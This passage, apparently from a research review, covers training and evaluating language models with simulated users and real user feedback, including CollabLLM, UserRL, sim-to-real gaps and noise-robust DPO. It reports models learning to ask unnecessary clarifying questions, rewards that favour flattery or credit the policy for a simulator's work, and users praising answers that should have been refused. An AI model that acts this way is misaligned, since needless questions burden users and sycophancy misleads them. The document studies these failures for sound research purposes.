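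Most developers prompt an ordinary assistant model to play the user. Suh and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on messages that real users wrote in WildChat. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, prefer a base model, which has been trained to continue human text but not to act as an assistant. Base models sometimes wander off topic, so an assistant model chooses the best of several messages the base model writes, but is not allowed to rewrite it.

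In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) train a simulator to write a private thought before each message. Their training data includes conversations in which real people reported why they sent a message and how they reacted to the response. They also train the simulator to be difficult in 13 ways, such as judging responses by hidden criteria, gradually shifting its demands and answering clarifying questions unhelpfully. The request to leave out the methodology would be a hidden criterion.

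### Comparing reactions to several responses

With a simulator, a developer can generate several responses to one prompt, collect a reaction to each, and score the reactions to rank the responses or form preference pairs. Zhang and colleagues' follow-up likelihood method also scores unseen responses, but it uses the same stock messages for every user, whereas a simulated user can object to something specific.

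If the simulated user above judged every candidate, its wish to leave out the methodology could become a general habit, as with real complaints. A simulator offers a remedy that a log doesn't, because the developer can put the same request to many different users. Suppose that, of ten simulated users, one wants the methodology left out, three would ask for it if it were missing, and six don't care. All ten want bullets. A satisfied user counts +1 and a complaint −1:

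| Response | Satisfied | Complaints | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three bullets, with methodology | 9 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Three bullets, without methodology | 7 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Paragraph, with methodology | 0 | 10 | −1.0 |

The summary that keeps the methodology now ranks first because the ranking counts satisfied users as well as those who complain. But the result depends on the mix of users. If five of the ten wanted the methodology left out and only one would miss it, the order of the top two would reverse. The developer can't learn from the simulator which mix is realistic, so that information still has to come from real users.

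### Crediting a response with what happens later

An immediate reaction can undervalue a clarifying question, which gives the user nothing to use yet. Wu and colleagues therefore simulate the next few exchanges and score the whole conversation. For a response y to conversation x, with hidden goal g and simulated continuation t, the reward is

$$\mathrm{MR}(y \mid x, g) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[R(x, y, t \mid g)\big]$$

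$$R = S(a, a^*) - \min(\lambda n, 1) + J$$

S compares the final answer a in the conversation with a reference answer a\*. The second term is a penalty for the n tokens the user reads and writes, and J is a language model's score, from 0 to 1, for qualities such as interactivity. Wu and colleagues approximate the average with three continuations, each with up to two further exchanges.

Suppose the model in the running example either writes the paragraph or asks, "Should I include the methodology?" Both conversations end with the same good summary, so S is 0.8 for each. If the model writes the paragraph, the user complains and the model revises it. That conversation takes 500 tokens, and J is 0.3. If the model asks the question, the user answers briefly and the model writes the summary. That conversation takes 250 tokens, and J is 0.9. With λ = 0.0001, the value Wu and colleagues use for documents,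 the total is 0.8 − 0.05 + 0.3 = 1.05 for the paragraph and 0.8 − 0.025 + 0.9 = 1.675 for the question. Without the simulated continuation, S would be 0 for the question because there would be no summary to score.

In this example, almost all of the question's advantage comes from J. Halving the user's reading saves only 0.025, so high scores from a judge that favors questions can easily outweigh the burden of asking them.

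Wu and colleagues sample several responses at each point in a conversation and rank them by this reward to form DPO pairs. They then add the chosen response and the simulated reply to the conversation and repeat the procedure. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 500 such conversations for each of three tasks. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user both in training and in the test below. The version that did best in that test continued to generate new comparisons during training.

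| Model | Documents (overlap with the goal) | Code passing tests | Math problems solved | Interactivity (documents / code / math) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% | 46 / 22 / 44 |
| Same, prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 62 / 34 / 46 |
| CollabLLM | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 92 / 52 / 60 |

Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18.5% in task performance over the best baseline; the absolute gains are between 1.8 and 4 points. The much larger gains in interactivity are less surprising because the reward includes a similar score. The interactivity judge gives its top score to an assistant that asks all relevant questions.

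The model also learned to ask for clarification when it didn't need to. On a separate set of questions about short stories, the share of questions on which it asked for clarification rose after training from 16% to 53% for ambiguous questions and from about 10% to about 28% for unambiguous ones.

The test with real people is stronger evidence. Wu and colleagues randomly assigned 201 paid participants to write a document with one of the three models over at least eight exchanges. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6%, and its users finished 10.4% faster than those using the original Llama and 15.6% faster than those using the prompted version. About 57% of CollabLLM users scored their finished document 9 or 10, compared with 39% of those using the original Llama. Some complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already provided. The study covered only writing, so it can't confirm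 the gains in code and math.

### Training inside simulated conversations

Qian and colleagues built eight environments for reinforcement learning, in which the policy does tasks such as booking travel, handling customer-service requests, persuading a user, or guessing what the user is thinking of. In most of them, a language model writes the user's side, while rules track progress and give rewards. In one, where the policy has to discover a mathematical function, a calculator takes the user's place. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on five of the environments and kept three for testing. Qwen3-32B simulated the user in training, and GPT-4o did so in the tests.

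A conversation's score is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by 0.8 for every earlier turn. A reward of 1 therefore counts as 0.8 in the second turn and about 0.41 in the fifth. This favors policies that make progress early, and it worked better than a plain sum (0.565 against 0.508 on average for the 8B model). Every response in a conversation receives equal credit, so a question that received no reward itself can still be credited for the success it led to.

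The trained 8B model's average of 0.565 exceeded Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.470 and GPT-4o's 0.445. But travel booking accounts for 471 of the 1,010 test cases, and without it the averages work out to about 0.56 for the trained model and 0.58 for Gemini. Some of the improvement may also come from imitation, because the policies first trained on 1,000 successful conversations in which GPT-4o wrote both sides.

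Five doctoral students in computer science then played the user in two guessing games. In one of them, the 8B model scored 0.78 with the students, compared with 0.56 with the simulated user, GPT-4o. The students gave hints, such as that an event happened in the past "but not that far", while GPT-4o only answered yes, no or maybe. Qian and colleagues call this test preliminary. It also didn't include an untrained model for comparison, so it doesn't show that the training helped people.

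Suh and colleagues tested that directly by training copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant with the same judges and algorithm, changing only the simulated user. The table shows how often each copy beat the untrained assistant on WildBench and in a study with 283 people. The participants wrote documents and, at every turn, chose between two side-by-side responses.

| Simulated user during training | Wins on WildBench | Wins with people |
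|---|---|---|
| Assistant model playing a user | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Same, with a real user's first message | 59.9% | not tested |
| Assistant model with a random persona | 61.3% | not tested |
| Model fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

Training the assistant with the simplest simulator raised its score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 but gave no measurable benefit to real people, so a high score with the training simulator is weak evidence that an assistant will help them. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator also beat the one trained with the simplest simulator in 57.3% of direct comparisons. A larger simulator model helped only if it had been fine-tuned on real messages.

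This seems to conflict with CollabLLM, where an assistant model also played the user and people liked the result. But the two experiments differed in their rewards as well as their simulators. Wu and colleagues gave their simulator a complete goal document and rewarded agreement with it, while Suh and colleagues relied on judges' opinions of the conversation. Wu and colleagues didn't vary the simulator, so their gain may come more from the reward than from how realistic the simulated user was.

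Other systems make the user harder to deal with. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes one that rewrites precise requests as vague ones and rewards the policy for respecting the user's preferences as well as completing the task. The policy learned to ask questions only when necessary, which CollabLLM had not fully managed.

### Critics that write feedback directly

A critic model reads the prompt, the response and a standard, such as a checklist or a reference answer, and describes where the response falls short, without playing the role of a user. For the paragraph in the running example, its critique might be, "The prompt asks for three bullet points, but the response is a single paragraph." There would be no reason for the critique to mention the methodology unless the standard covered it. A developer can use this critique in the same ways as a human one.

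Qian and colleagues use both a simulated user and a model critic in a task where the policy must clarify a vague request. One model call plays the user and answers the policy's question without seeing the missing details. A second call, the critic, has the list of details and records which ones the question covers. The policy earns a reward of 1.0 for an important detail and 0.4 for a minor one, and loses 0.2 for each additional detail in the same question.

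Unlike a model critic, a simulated user can show how a conversation would continue. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a user asks for code that splits a text file into words. One response assumes which words to remove, and another asks the user. A judge that scored only the immediate response for helpfulness preferred the one that made assumptions because it looked more complete. The response that asked did better in the simulated conversation, because the assumptions turned out to be wrong.

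A simulated user is less useful for finding factual errors. Wu and colleagues tell their simulated user that someone with little knowledge may not notice false statements. This is realistic, but such a user may thank the model for a wrong answer. A critic with a reliable reference answer can catch the error even if a user would not. Neither the simulated user nor the critic can supply new evidence about what people want, since a developer has to write the user's goal or the critic's standard, or extract it from real data.

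Critics also make mistakes, as the unreliable diagnoses in HINT showed, and giving them a concrete standard probably helps. Mehri and colleagues used critics to improve descriptions of users. A simulator acted out each description, and two 4-billion-parameter critics compared the simulated conversation with the real one and wrote down what the description had missed. A model then revised the description. Another judge rated how faithfully the simulator reproduced the user, and the rating rose from 3.4 to 4.9 out of 10 after one round and to 6.1 after ten. Mehri and colleagues then trained the model to write the improved descriptions without the critiques.

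Phan and colleagues combine the two roles. After a conversation, a critic they call a coach reads each response together with the simulated user's private thought and next message, and writes a short note on what the policy could have done better. In the running example, the thought might be "My manager only reads the findings", and the note might advise the policy to ask who the summary is for. As in SDPO, the model then rescores its original response with this note in the prompt. If Δ is the change in a token's log-probability, the additional loss for that token is

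$$-\sigma(\beta\Delta)\,\log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

with the weight σ(βΔ) held fixed. If β is 1, the word "The" at the start of the paragraph, with its Δ of −2.08, gets a weight of 0.11, while a token with a Δ of +2.08 gets 0.89. Unlike SDPO, this loss never pushes a token down. It raises "The" slightly, and any penalty for the paragraph has to come from the task reward.

They tested the method in the eight UserRL environments with nine simulated users not used in training. The policy averaged 26.1 after training with GPT-5.5 as the user, 29.5 with their own simulator, and 31.1 with their simulator and the coach. The order was the same for all nine test users, so the gains don't depend on any one simulator. But all nine were language models, and Suh and colleagues' results are a reason to check such gains with people.

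## How simulated users differ from real ones

In the experiment by Suh and colleagues, training with the simplest simulated user raised an assistant's score by 20 points but didn't make people like it better. One reason may be that simulated users behave differently from people, and three recent studies measured how. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles airline and retail requests, then ran 31 simulated users on the same 165 tasks. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in four countries for some of the retail tasks. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared simulated students with real ones in math tutoring.

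The table shows the share of user messages with each feature. GPT-4o simulated the user in the first two studies and Qwen 3.5 9B in the third.

| Feature of the message | People | Simulated user | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Polite wording | 19.9% | 39.2% | Seshadri and colleagues |
| Change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | Zhou and colleagues |
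| Question | 9.8% | 18.8% | Seshadri and colleagues |
| Clarifying question | 37.1% | 75.1% | Jeong and colleagues |
| Misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | Jeong and colleagues |

### How the differences distort feedback

Simulated users differ most from real ones in wording. Zhou and colleagues measured politeness at 49.0% for GPT-4o and 15.3% for people. Their similarity score, which is twice the smaller value divided by the sum of the two, is 48 out of 100 for this pair. Averaged over several features of style, the best simulator in their main results scored 60.8, while separate groups of people scored 87.4 when compared with one another. Differences in message length are less consistent. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, simulated users wrote about as many words per message as people did.

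A real user might write, "I asked for bullets." A simulated one might write, "Thank you for the summary! Could you please put it into three bullet points, so I can share it with my team?" A keyword list that counts thanks as praise would score the simulated message as a success, and a detector could classify it as a new task. But the simulated message is a better critique because it specifies the number of bullets and gives a reason. Methods that learn from critiques may therefore look more effective in simulation than they are on real logs.

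Simulated users are also too cooperative. When a request fails, GPT-4o often suggests another route, such as looking up the customer by email address, whereas a person might call the airline's fees ridiculous. Zhou and colleagues counted such changes of approach in all messages, not just those after an error, so their counts don't directly measure reactions to errors. When a simulated user works around a bad response instead of complaining, a developer who treats silence as approval will label the response good. Ratings show a similar bias. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the human participants, and its scores were 1.11 points higher for the agent's human-likeness and 0.83 points higher for willingness to use it again, on scales with three to five options. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the task had succeeded.

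Simulated customers also tend to give all their details at once, while a real customer may just ask for help with a return. In the running example, a simulated user might ask at the start for "three bullet points without the methodology." The preference would then be part of the prompt, and any preference pair built from the conversation would be clean. But the policy would only learn to follow complete instructions, not to ask about a missing preference or handle one that comes up later.

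Simulated users also resemble one another. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) sampled 2,000 opening messages each from real users and from GPT-4o acting as a user, then measured how much the wording differed between messages from the same source. Real users scored 94% and GPT-4o 74%, with higher scores meaning fewer shared words. This weakens the case for showing one response to ten simulated users and counting their complaints, because ten users who react alike provide little more information than one.

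### Drift back to the assistant role

Jeong and colleagues looked for the cause of these habits inside the model. They had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on 720 real conversations twice, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's. They then subtracted the model's average activations for the assistant's reflections from those for the user's, which gave a direction associated with the user role. They could then steer the model by adding this direction to its activations as it wrote.

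When the model was not told to act as a user, its requests scored 1.5 out of 5 for resemblance to real users' messages. Steering toward the user role at the most effective layers raised the score to 3.8, and steering the opposite way lowered it to about 1. Most of the 20 assistant traits tested, such as being cooperative or accommodating, pointed away from the user direction, though only modestly. This is good evidence that the assistant's habits have an identifiable internal basis, but most of the work used one 9-billion-parameter model, and language models scored the results.

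The same direction can also be used to measure drift. In 100 conversations of 20 to 40 messages, the model's activation along this direction weakened as the conversation went on, for all four user descriptions the researchers supplied. Later reactions are therefore likely to be less realistic than earlier ones. In the worst case, the simulated user stops complaining and writes the three bullets itself. A reward based on the finished document, like the one in CollabLLM, would then credit the policy for the simulated user's work.

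Steering doesn't fix the problem. At the highest strength, the simulated students misunderstood nearly as often as real ones (18.9% against 21.5% of messages). But their rate of mistakes rose from 12.7% to 24.7% of messages, compared with 9.7% for real students. In a separate test on real chat logs, steering made the model predict more often that the user would give up, but it didn't predict when any more accurately. Steering also weakened the traits of the user the model was supposed to play.

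### What too few complaints do to the reward

As a hypothetical example, suppose real users complain about 60% of bad answers and 10% of good ones, while a simulated user complains about 20% and 5%. An answer gets +1 if the user doesn't complain and −1 if the user does.

| Who reacts | Good answer | Bad answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.8 | 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.2 | 1.0 |
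| Simulated user | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.6 | 0.3 |

The good answer still ranks first, but the average reward for a bad one is now positive. If the reward serves directly as the advantage, as in OpenClaw-RL, an update after a bad answer will usually make that answer more likely. Over many samples, the larger increases for good answers outweigh the increases for bad ones. Any other terms the developer adds to the reward, such as a judge's score for friendliness, can also outweigh a gap of 0.3 more easily than a gap of 1.0.

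The simulated user also produces fewer and less accurate preference pairs. Suppose a developer shows both answers to a user and forms a pair whenever the user complains about only one. If the reactions to the two answers are independent, real users produce a pair in 58% of comparisons, and 93% of those pairs are in the right order. The simulated user produces a pair in 23% of comparisons, and 83% of those are in the right order.

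Collecting more simulated reactions can solve this. About seven of them separate the two answers as reliably as one real reaction, and they are easy to generate. A harder problem is that the simulated user may overlook some faults more than others. Suppose the model responds to the request for a summary with three unnecessary questions. Real users complain 70% of the time, but the simulated user answers the questions and complains only 10% of the time. For the paragraph, the rates are 60% and 20%, as for the bad answer above. Real users prefer the paragraph (−0.2 against −0.4), while the simulated user prefers the questions (0.8 against 0.6). More simulated reactions would only make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

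### *Lost in Simulation*

Seshadri and colleagues tested whether simulated users predict how often an agent succeeds with people. They trained no models, so the study is evidence about evaluation. They used GPT-4o as the agent throughout. They first ran each of τ-bench's retail tasks five times, with GPT-4o also simulating the user, and sorted the tasks by success rate into six levels, from 0% to 100%. They then chose three tasks from each level, 18 in all.

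They recruited about 40 people for each of nine groups, except for one group of 22. Six of the groups were in the United States, where they recruited white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) in three age ranges. The others were people aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each participant did two harder and two easier tasks. The calibration error is the average gap between success rates with people and with simulated users, weighted by the share w of human attempts at each level i:

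$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i w_i\,\big|s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}}\big|$$

| Group | Ages | Success with people | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, both dialects | All | 45.2% | 15.1 |
| Standard American English | All | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| AAVE | All | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India | 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

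The agent's success rate with the simulated user was too low on the hardest tasks and too high on easier ones. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with the simulated user but succeeded with 30.8% of US participants. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated user, it succeeded with only 39.0% of US participants. In the comparison across countries, the simulated success rate was also too high on the easiest tasks.

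Some of this pattern probably comes from how the researchers built the levels. An agent that succeeds on a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing all five runs, which would put the task in the hardest level. Any error in a measured success rate of 0% is also an underestimate, and any error in a rate of 100% is an overestimate. New simulated runs on the 18 tasks would have shown how much of the gap was due to chance.

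This can't explain the gap between dialects, because every group drew from the same tasks. The difference in success between dialects remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap was largest among people over 55, with 52.1% success for Standard American English and 33.4% for AAVE. Differences between countries were not significant. The US figure of 15.1 comes from recruiting the two dialect groups in similar numbers, so the figure for a sample that matched the population would probably be closer to 11.7.

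Zhou and colleagues made a similar calculation on all 165 tasks but defined difficulty by the average over all their simulators, which reduces the selection problem. GPT-4o's calibration error was 9.6 points, only slightly more than the 8.1 points between groups of people. So a simulated user can predict success rates fairly well even if it doesn't write like a person. Most general-purpose models still made the agent look better than it was. Its success rate was as high as 77.8% with these simulators, compared with 63.6% with people.

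The causes of failure may matter more for training than the overall failure rate. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, and judged who was responsible. With simulated users, the agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of cases and the user alone in 40.0%. With people, the agent alone was at fault in 24.5% and the user alone in 62.2%. An agent trained in simulation would get less practice at catching customers' misunderstandings, which seem to be the more common problem in real use.

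### Errors that simulators share

Changing the model that plays the user can change the result. In the same study, the agent's success rate across all 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% with four simulated users.

In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) asked six language models from four families to answer 60 opinion survey questions as people from 12 countries, and compared their answers with real survey results. 58% of the variance in the models' errors was common to all six, so averaging their answers can reduce only the other 42%. Agreement among the models is also weak evidence that they are right, because they can all make the same error.

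Comparisons between countries are more reliable than estimates for single countries, because about 65% of the shared error was the same in every country and disappeared when Zerhoudi subtracted one country's result from another's. Disagreement among the models was also a better sign of error in comparisons. An estimate that was off by more than ten percentage points showed more disagreement than an accurate one 87% of the time for comparisons, but only 71% of the time for single countries. Even if people handled the 20% of comparisons with the most disagreement, 54.8% of the remaining comparisons with a clear verdict would be wrong, down from 63.7%.

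The study used survey answers, so its percentages may not apply to reactions in a conversation, but the same reasoning does. If simulated users complain about every answer 5 percentage points less often than real users do, the error cancels when a developer compares two answers. In the invented example, the simulated user complains 5 points too rarely about good answers and 40 points too rarely about bad ones. Comparing the two cancels only 5 points, and adding more simulated users with the same bias doesn't reduce the remaining 35-point error.

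### Remedies measured against human behavior

Telling the model to behave more like a person is the easiest remedy, but its results are mixed. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings and tried it with GPT-5 mini on 50 tasks. Some behaviors improved, but the overall similarity score, which combines behavior, ratings and task outcomes, fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues had more success with targeted instructions, such as limiting politeness, which reduced calibration error for some of the worst-served groups.

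#### Training on real logs

Naous and colleagues trained a user model, UserLM-8b, on about 344,000 WildChat conversations. It learned to predict the user's next message from a short summary of the user's goal and the conversation so far, and to end the conversation where the user had. They measured its fit by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step. On conversations from other WildChat users, UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 4.3. The best prompted assistant model they list, with only 1 billion parameters, scored 16.1, and an 8-billion-parameter assistant did worse, at 21.4. UserLM-8b's opening messages were also about as varied as real ones.

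When UserLM-8b replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user in coding and math conversations, the assistant's success rate fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. The lower rate may be closer to what people would experience, but the comparison has no human result for the same tasks, and a simulated user can be harder to help without being more realistic. In customer service, Zhou and colleagues scored UserLM-8b's overall similarity to real users at 62.0, below most of the general-purpose models in their main results. It gave nearly twice as many order numbers and similar identifiers per message as people did, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. They suspect that models like this struggle to follow these tasks' complicated instructions.

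On τ-bench, Phan and colleagues found that an agent's success rate with simulators trained to simulate users, including their own, was within 10.3 percentage points of its rate with people. With every model that lacked such training, the difference was at least 14.9 points. The agent succeeded 82.4% to 84.4% of the time with three leading commercial models, compared with 63.6% with people. But Zhou and colleagues also obtained 63.6% with people, using GPT-5.2 as the agent, whereas Phan and colleagues report using GPT-5.5. If Phan and colleagues reused the earlier figure, a stronger agent could explain part of the gap.

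#### Base models

Kang and colleagues compared seven base models with their assistant versions. A model that has learned how people write should predict real messages about as well as its own. This was roughly true of the base models, but the assistant versions predicted their own text very well and human text much less well. Each pair shares its pretraining, so the difference must come from the later training. Naous and colleagues likewise found that UserLM fitted real messages better when they started from a base model. Both results concern how well the models imitate users' text, and neither study trained an assistant with the resulting simulator.

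#### Better descriptions of users

Mehri and colleagues used critiques to refine user descriptions, which developers can reuse with any simulator. After training on 3,200 conversations, their 4-billion-parameter model wrote descriptions that led to more faithful simulations than GPT-5.5's did, including on tasks the user had never attempted. Its descriptions also preserved more of the variety among users. GPT-5.4 mini played both the user and the assistant and judged the results, although the researchers checked its judgments against people's. A good description isn't enough if the simulator doesn't follow it. Before any refinement, keeping the best of three simulated conversations instead of generating only one raised fidelity from 3.4 to 4.4 out of 10.

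#### Calibration against people

A developer can also correct a simulator's output without changing the simulator. Zerhoudi used data from seven countries to estimate the models' average error on each survey question, then subtracted that error from their answers for the other five. The mean error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. Corrections taken from unrelated questions raised it to 24.6 points, so the improvement came from matching each correction to its question.

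In the invented example, a sample of real reactions would show that simulated complaint rates of 5% and 20% correspond to real rates of 10% and 60%. A straight line between these points converts a simulated rate s into an estimated real rate h:

$$h = 10 + \frac{50}{15}(s - 5)$$

For the answer with unnecessary questions, the simulated rate rises from 10% to 27%, still far below the real rate of 70%. The human sample therefore has to include each kind of fault the developer cares about. Zhou and colleagues recommend a similar check for evaluation, in which developers compare agents broadly in simulation, have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and report whether the ranking holds.

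### Does a more realistic user train a better policy?

A simulated user's realism may not predict its usefulness for training. Only training a policy with one user and testing it with another shows how useful it is. Phan and colleagues, like Qian and colleagues, tested their agents with simulated users they hadn't trained with. Training with their own simulator instead of GPT-5.5 improved scores by 1.5 to 4.6 points, depending on the test user. The agents therefore hadn't merely adapted to one simulator's quirks, but the test users may share some of its errors.

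Suh and colleagues also tested their assistants across simulators. The table shows judges' scores out of 100 for the untrained assistant and for two trained copies.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with role-playing model | Trained with log-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Log-trained model | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Log-trained model, data from another period | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

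With the role-playing user, the two trained assistants looked equally good. The log-trained users scored them almost ten points apart, and people also saw a difference, preferring the second assistant in direct comparisons. Testing with a different kind of simulator is therefore an easy way to spot a problem, but it doesn't replace testing with people. Both log-trained users also scored the first assistant about 12 points above the untrained one, an improvement that people didn't notice in the writing tasks they tried.

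The benefit of a realistic simulated user depended on the task. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the log-trained user met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements in creative writing, and 10.2 points more in editing, than the one trained with the role-playing user. The two assistants did not differ significantly in math and coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in math and coding depends mostly on finding the correct answer, while success in open-ended tasks depends on adapting to what the user wants.

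In all these runs, the reward came from judges, not from the simulated user. The experiment shows that realistic messages can make training more useful, but not what happens when the reward depends on the simulated user's complaints. A direct test would be to train several policies with simulated users that differ only in how often they complain, then compare how the policies perform with real people.

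## Noise and bias in real users' feedback

Real users are the standard for judging simulated ones, but their feedback contains errors too. Accidental errors, such as misreading an answer or clicking the wrong button, average out with enough data. But users also make systematic errors, such as preferring answers that agree with them, and more data only makes the model more confident in those errors.

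### Random errors

Suppose the user in the running example would choose the bulleted summary over the paragraph with probability p, and an accident reverses the recorded choice with probability ε. The log shows the bullets as the winner either if the user chose them and nothing went wrong, or if the user chose the paragraph and the record flipped:

$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

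With p = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, the observed preference is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. In the Bradley-Terry model, the reward difference is log(p / (1 − p)), so it falls from 1.39 to 0.75. A model trained on these records would underestimate how much users like bullets by almost half, but it would still rank the bullets first. The observed preference is (1 − 2ε) times as far from one half as the true preference, so both are on the same side of one half as long as ε is below one half.

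Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct for the flips in the loss. Write L(a, b) for the ordinary DPO loss with a as the chosen response and b as the rejected one. If the log lists w as chosen and l as rejected, the corrected loss is

$$\hat L(w,l) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l) - \varepsilon\,L(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The formula subtracts some of the loss that the pair would have with its responses swapped. In the DPO example from the first section, the margin was 0.5 and the loss was 0.47. Swapping the responses would raise the loss to 0.97. For ε = 0.2, the corrected loss is 0.31 if the logged order is right and 1.14 if it is wrong. The order is right 80% of the time, so the corrected loss averages 0.47, the same as the loss without errors. This works for any margin, because the terms with L(l, w) cancel in the average.

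The correction can't restore the information that the flips destroyed. According to Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' analysis, a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as with clean data, which is 2.8 times as many at ε = 0.2 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4. The correction also makes the updates larger. At ε = 0.2, it adds a constant 1/3 to the weight of every update, however well the policy already orders the pair. In ordinary DPO, the weight shrinks as the policy learns, so training for a long time on a small set of pairs is probably riskier with the correction.

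Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method by having GPT-2 Large continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true reward. They flipped 40% of the preferences at random. After 1,000 steps, the corrected loss reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO on clean data, while ordinary DPO on the flipped data reached 0.88. This is a good result under the conditions the method assumes, which are random flips at a known rate. With real logs, the developer has to estimate the rate, which the researchers recommend doing by cross-validation.

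### Errors that lean one way

The corrected loss uses the same ε for every pair. Suppose 0.2 is right for most pairs, but when one answer flatters the user and the other corrects a mistake, users choose the flattery 70% of the time even though it is the worse answer. The loss treats that 70% as a true preference that random flips have weakened, and reverses the formula above to recover it:

$$p = \frac{\tilde p - \varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon} = \frac{0.7-0.2}{0.6} \approx 0.83$$

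The reward difference in favor of flattery rises from 0.85 to 1.61, so the correction nearly doubles the error. To fix this, the developer would have to know which pairs involve flattery and how strongly it sways people, and the log contains neither.

#### Silence

Users who stop writing may have what they wanted or may have given up, and most don't say which. Developers who train on silence have to pick one interpretation. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an editor plugin for code completion that reports a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds or makes another edit. A programmer who spends 15 seconds checking a good suggestion is therefore recorded as rejecting it. Similarly, the BlenderBot proxy that counted any reply as a success treated leaving the chat as a failure.

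The opposite rule, which treats silence as approval, fails in a more harmful way. Suppose 80% of satisfied users and 50% of dissatisfied users leave without comment. On an easy task that satisfies 70% of users, 79% of the silent users are satisfied, so the rule would mislabel about one in five of them. On a hard task that satisfies 30%, only 41% of the silent users are satisfied, so the rule would mislabel most of them. Its errors would therefore be most common where the model most needs correcting.

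#### Who complains, and about what

If a developer ignores silence, the data comes only from people who speak up, and some speak up far more than others. Suppose 1,000 users each have ten conversations. Twenty of them want shorter answers and say so in half of their conversations, which makes 100 complaints. The other 980 prefer longer answers but say so in only one conversation in 200, which makes 49. The log then contains about twice as many complaints from users who want shorter answers. Counting each person only once would give about 48 people asking for longer answers and 20 asking for shorter ones.

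The interface also influences what people report. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed ChatGPT users and found that they used the feedback buttons mainly to report performance problems. They raised social and ethical concerns, such as biased or misleading answers, less often, although OpenAI had asked for feedback on risks and harms. A small number of bias reports is therefore weak evidence that the answers were fair.

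#### Changed requests

Li and colleagues sort the components of user feedback into Fixes, which the prompt requires, Specs, which are optional additions, and Null, which is unusable. "Leave out the methodology" counts as a Spec, even though it looks like a complaint. In 15,000 feedback instances from real conversations, Qwen3-8B classified 19.4% of the components as Fixes, 42.9% as Specs and 37.7% as Null. Ministral 14B produced almost the same shares. Both models could misunderstand the categories in the same way, but even a rough count suggests that most of what users write after a response isn't evidence of a fault in it.

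When Li and colleagues trained Ministral on Specs and Fixes in the same way, its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 64.6%, compared with 66.4% when they kept the two separate. Without the original prompt, the model could no longer distinguish them properly, and the win rate fell to 64.0%. These differences are small but several times the variation between runs. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' check of whether feedback should apply to every user serves a similar purpose to separating Specs from Fixes.

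#### Users who are wrong

Suppose the summary correctly states that sales rose by 3%, and the user replies, "It was 5%." A method that builds a new answer from this reply could put the false figure in the chosen response, and SDPO could lower the probability of the correct figure. Users may also be satisfied for the wrong reason, like the simulated customers who thanked a model for failed tasks.

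Li and colleagues also had a stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, check whether feedback was relevant to the response, supported as a diagnosis, specific, and possible to act on. For each task in the training data, they examined the first point where the user could react. Real users' feedback passed all four tests in 50.4% of tasks, compared with 97.0% for simulated users. Matching the kinds of task barely narrowed the gap, to 54.0% against 96.7%. These figures don't isolate the users who were wrong, but they show that developers can accept little of a real log without checking it.

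### Praise for harmful answers

Learning from praise can reinforce answers that a model should not have given, although it seems safer than learning from complaints because it needs no correction or second response. Liu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts that led to praise, 1,000 that led to criticism and 1,000 at random from each of two datasets, LMSYS and WildChat. In both datasets, an automatic toxicity scorer rated the prompts that led to praise slightly more toxic than the others. When Liu and colleagues read examples, they found users praising the model for answering requests that it should have refused.

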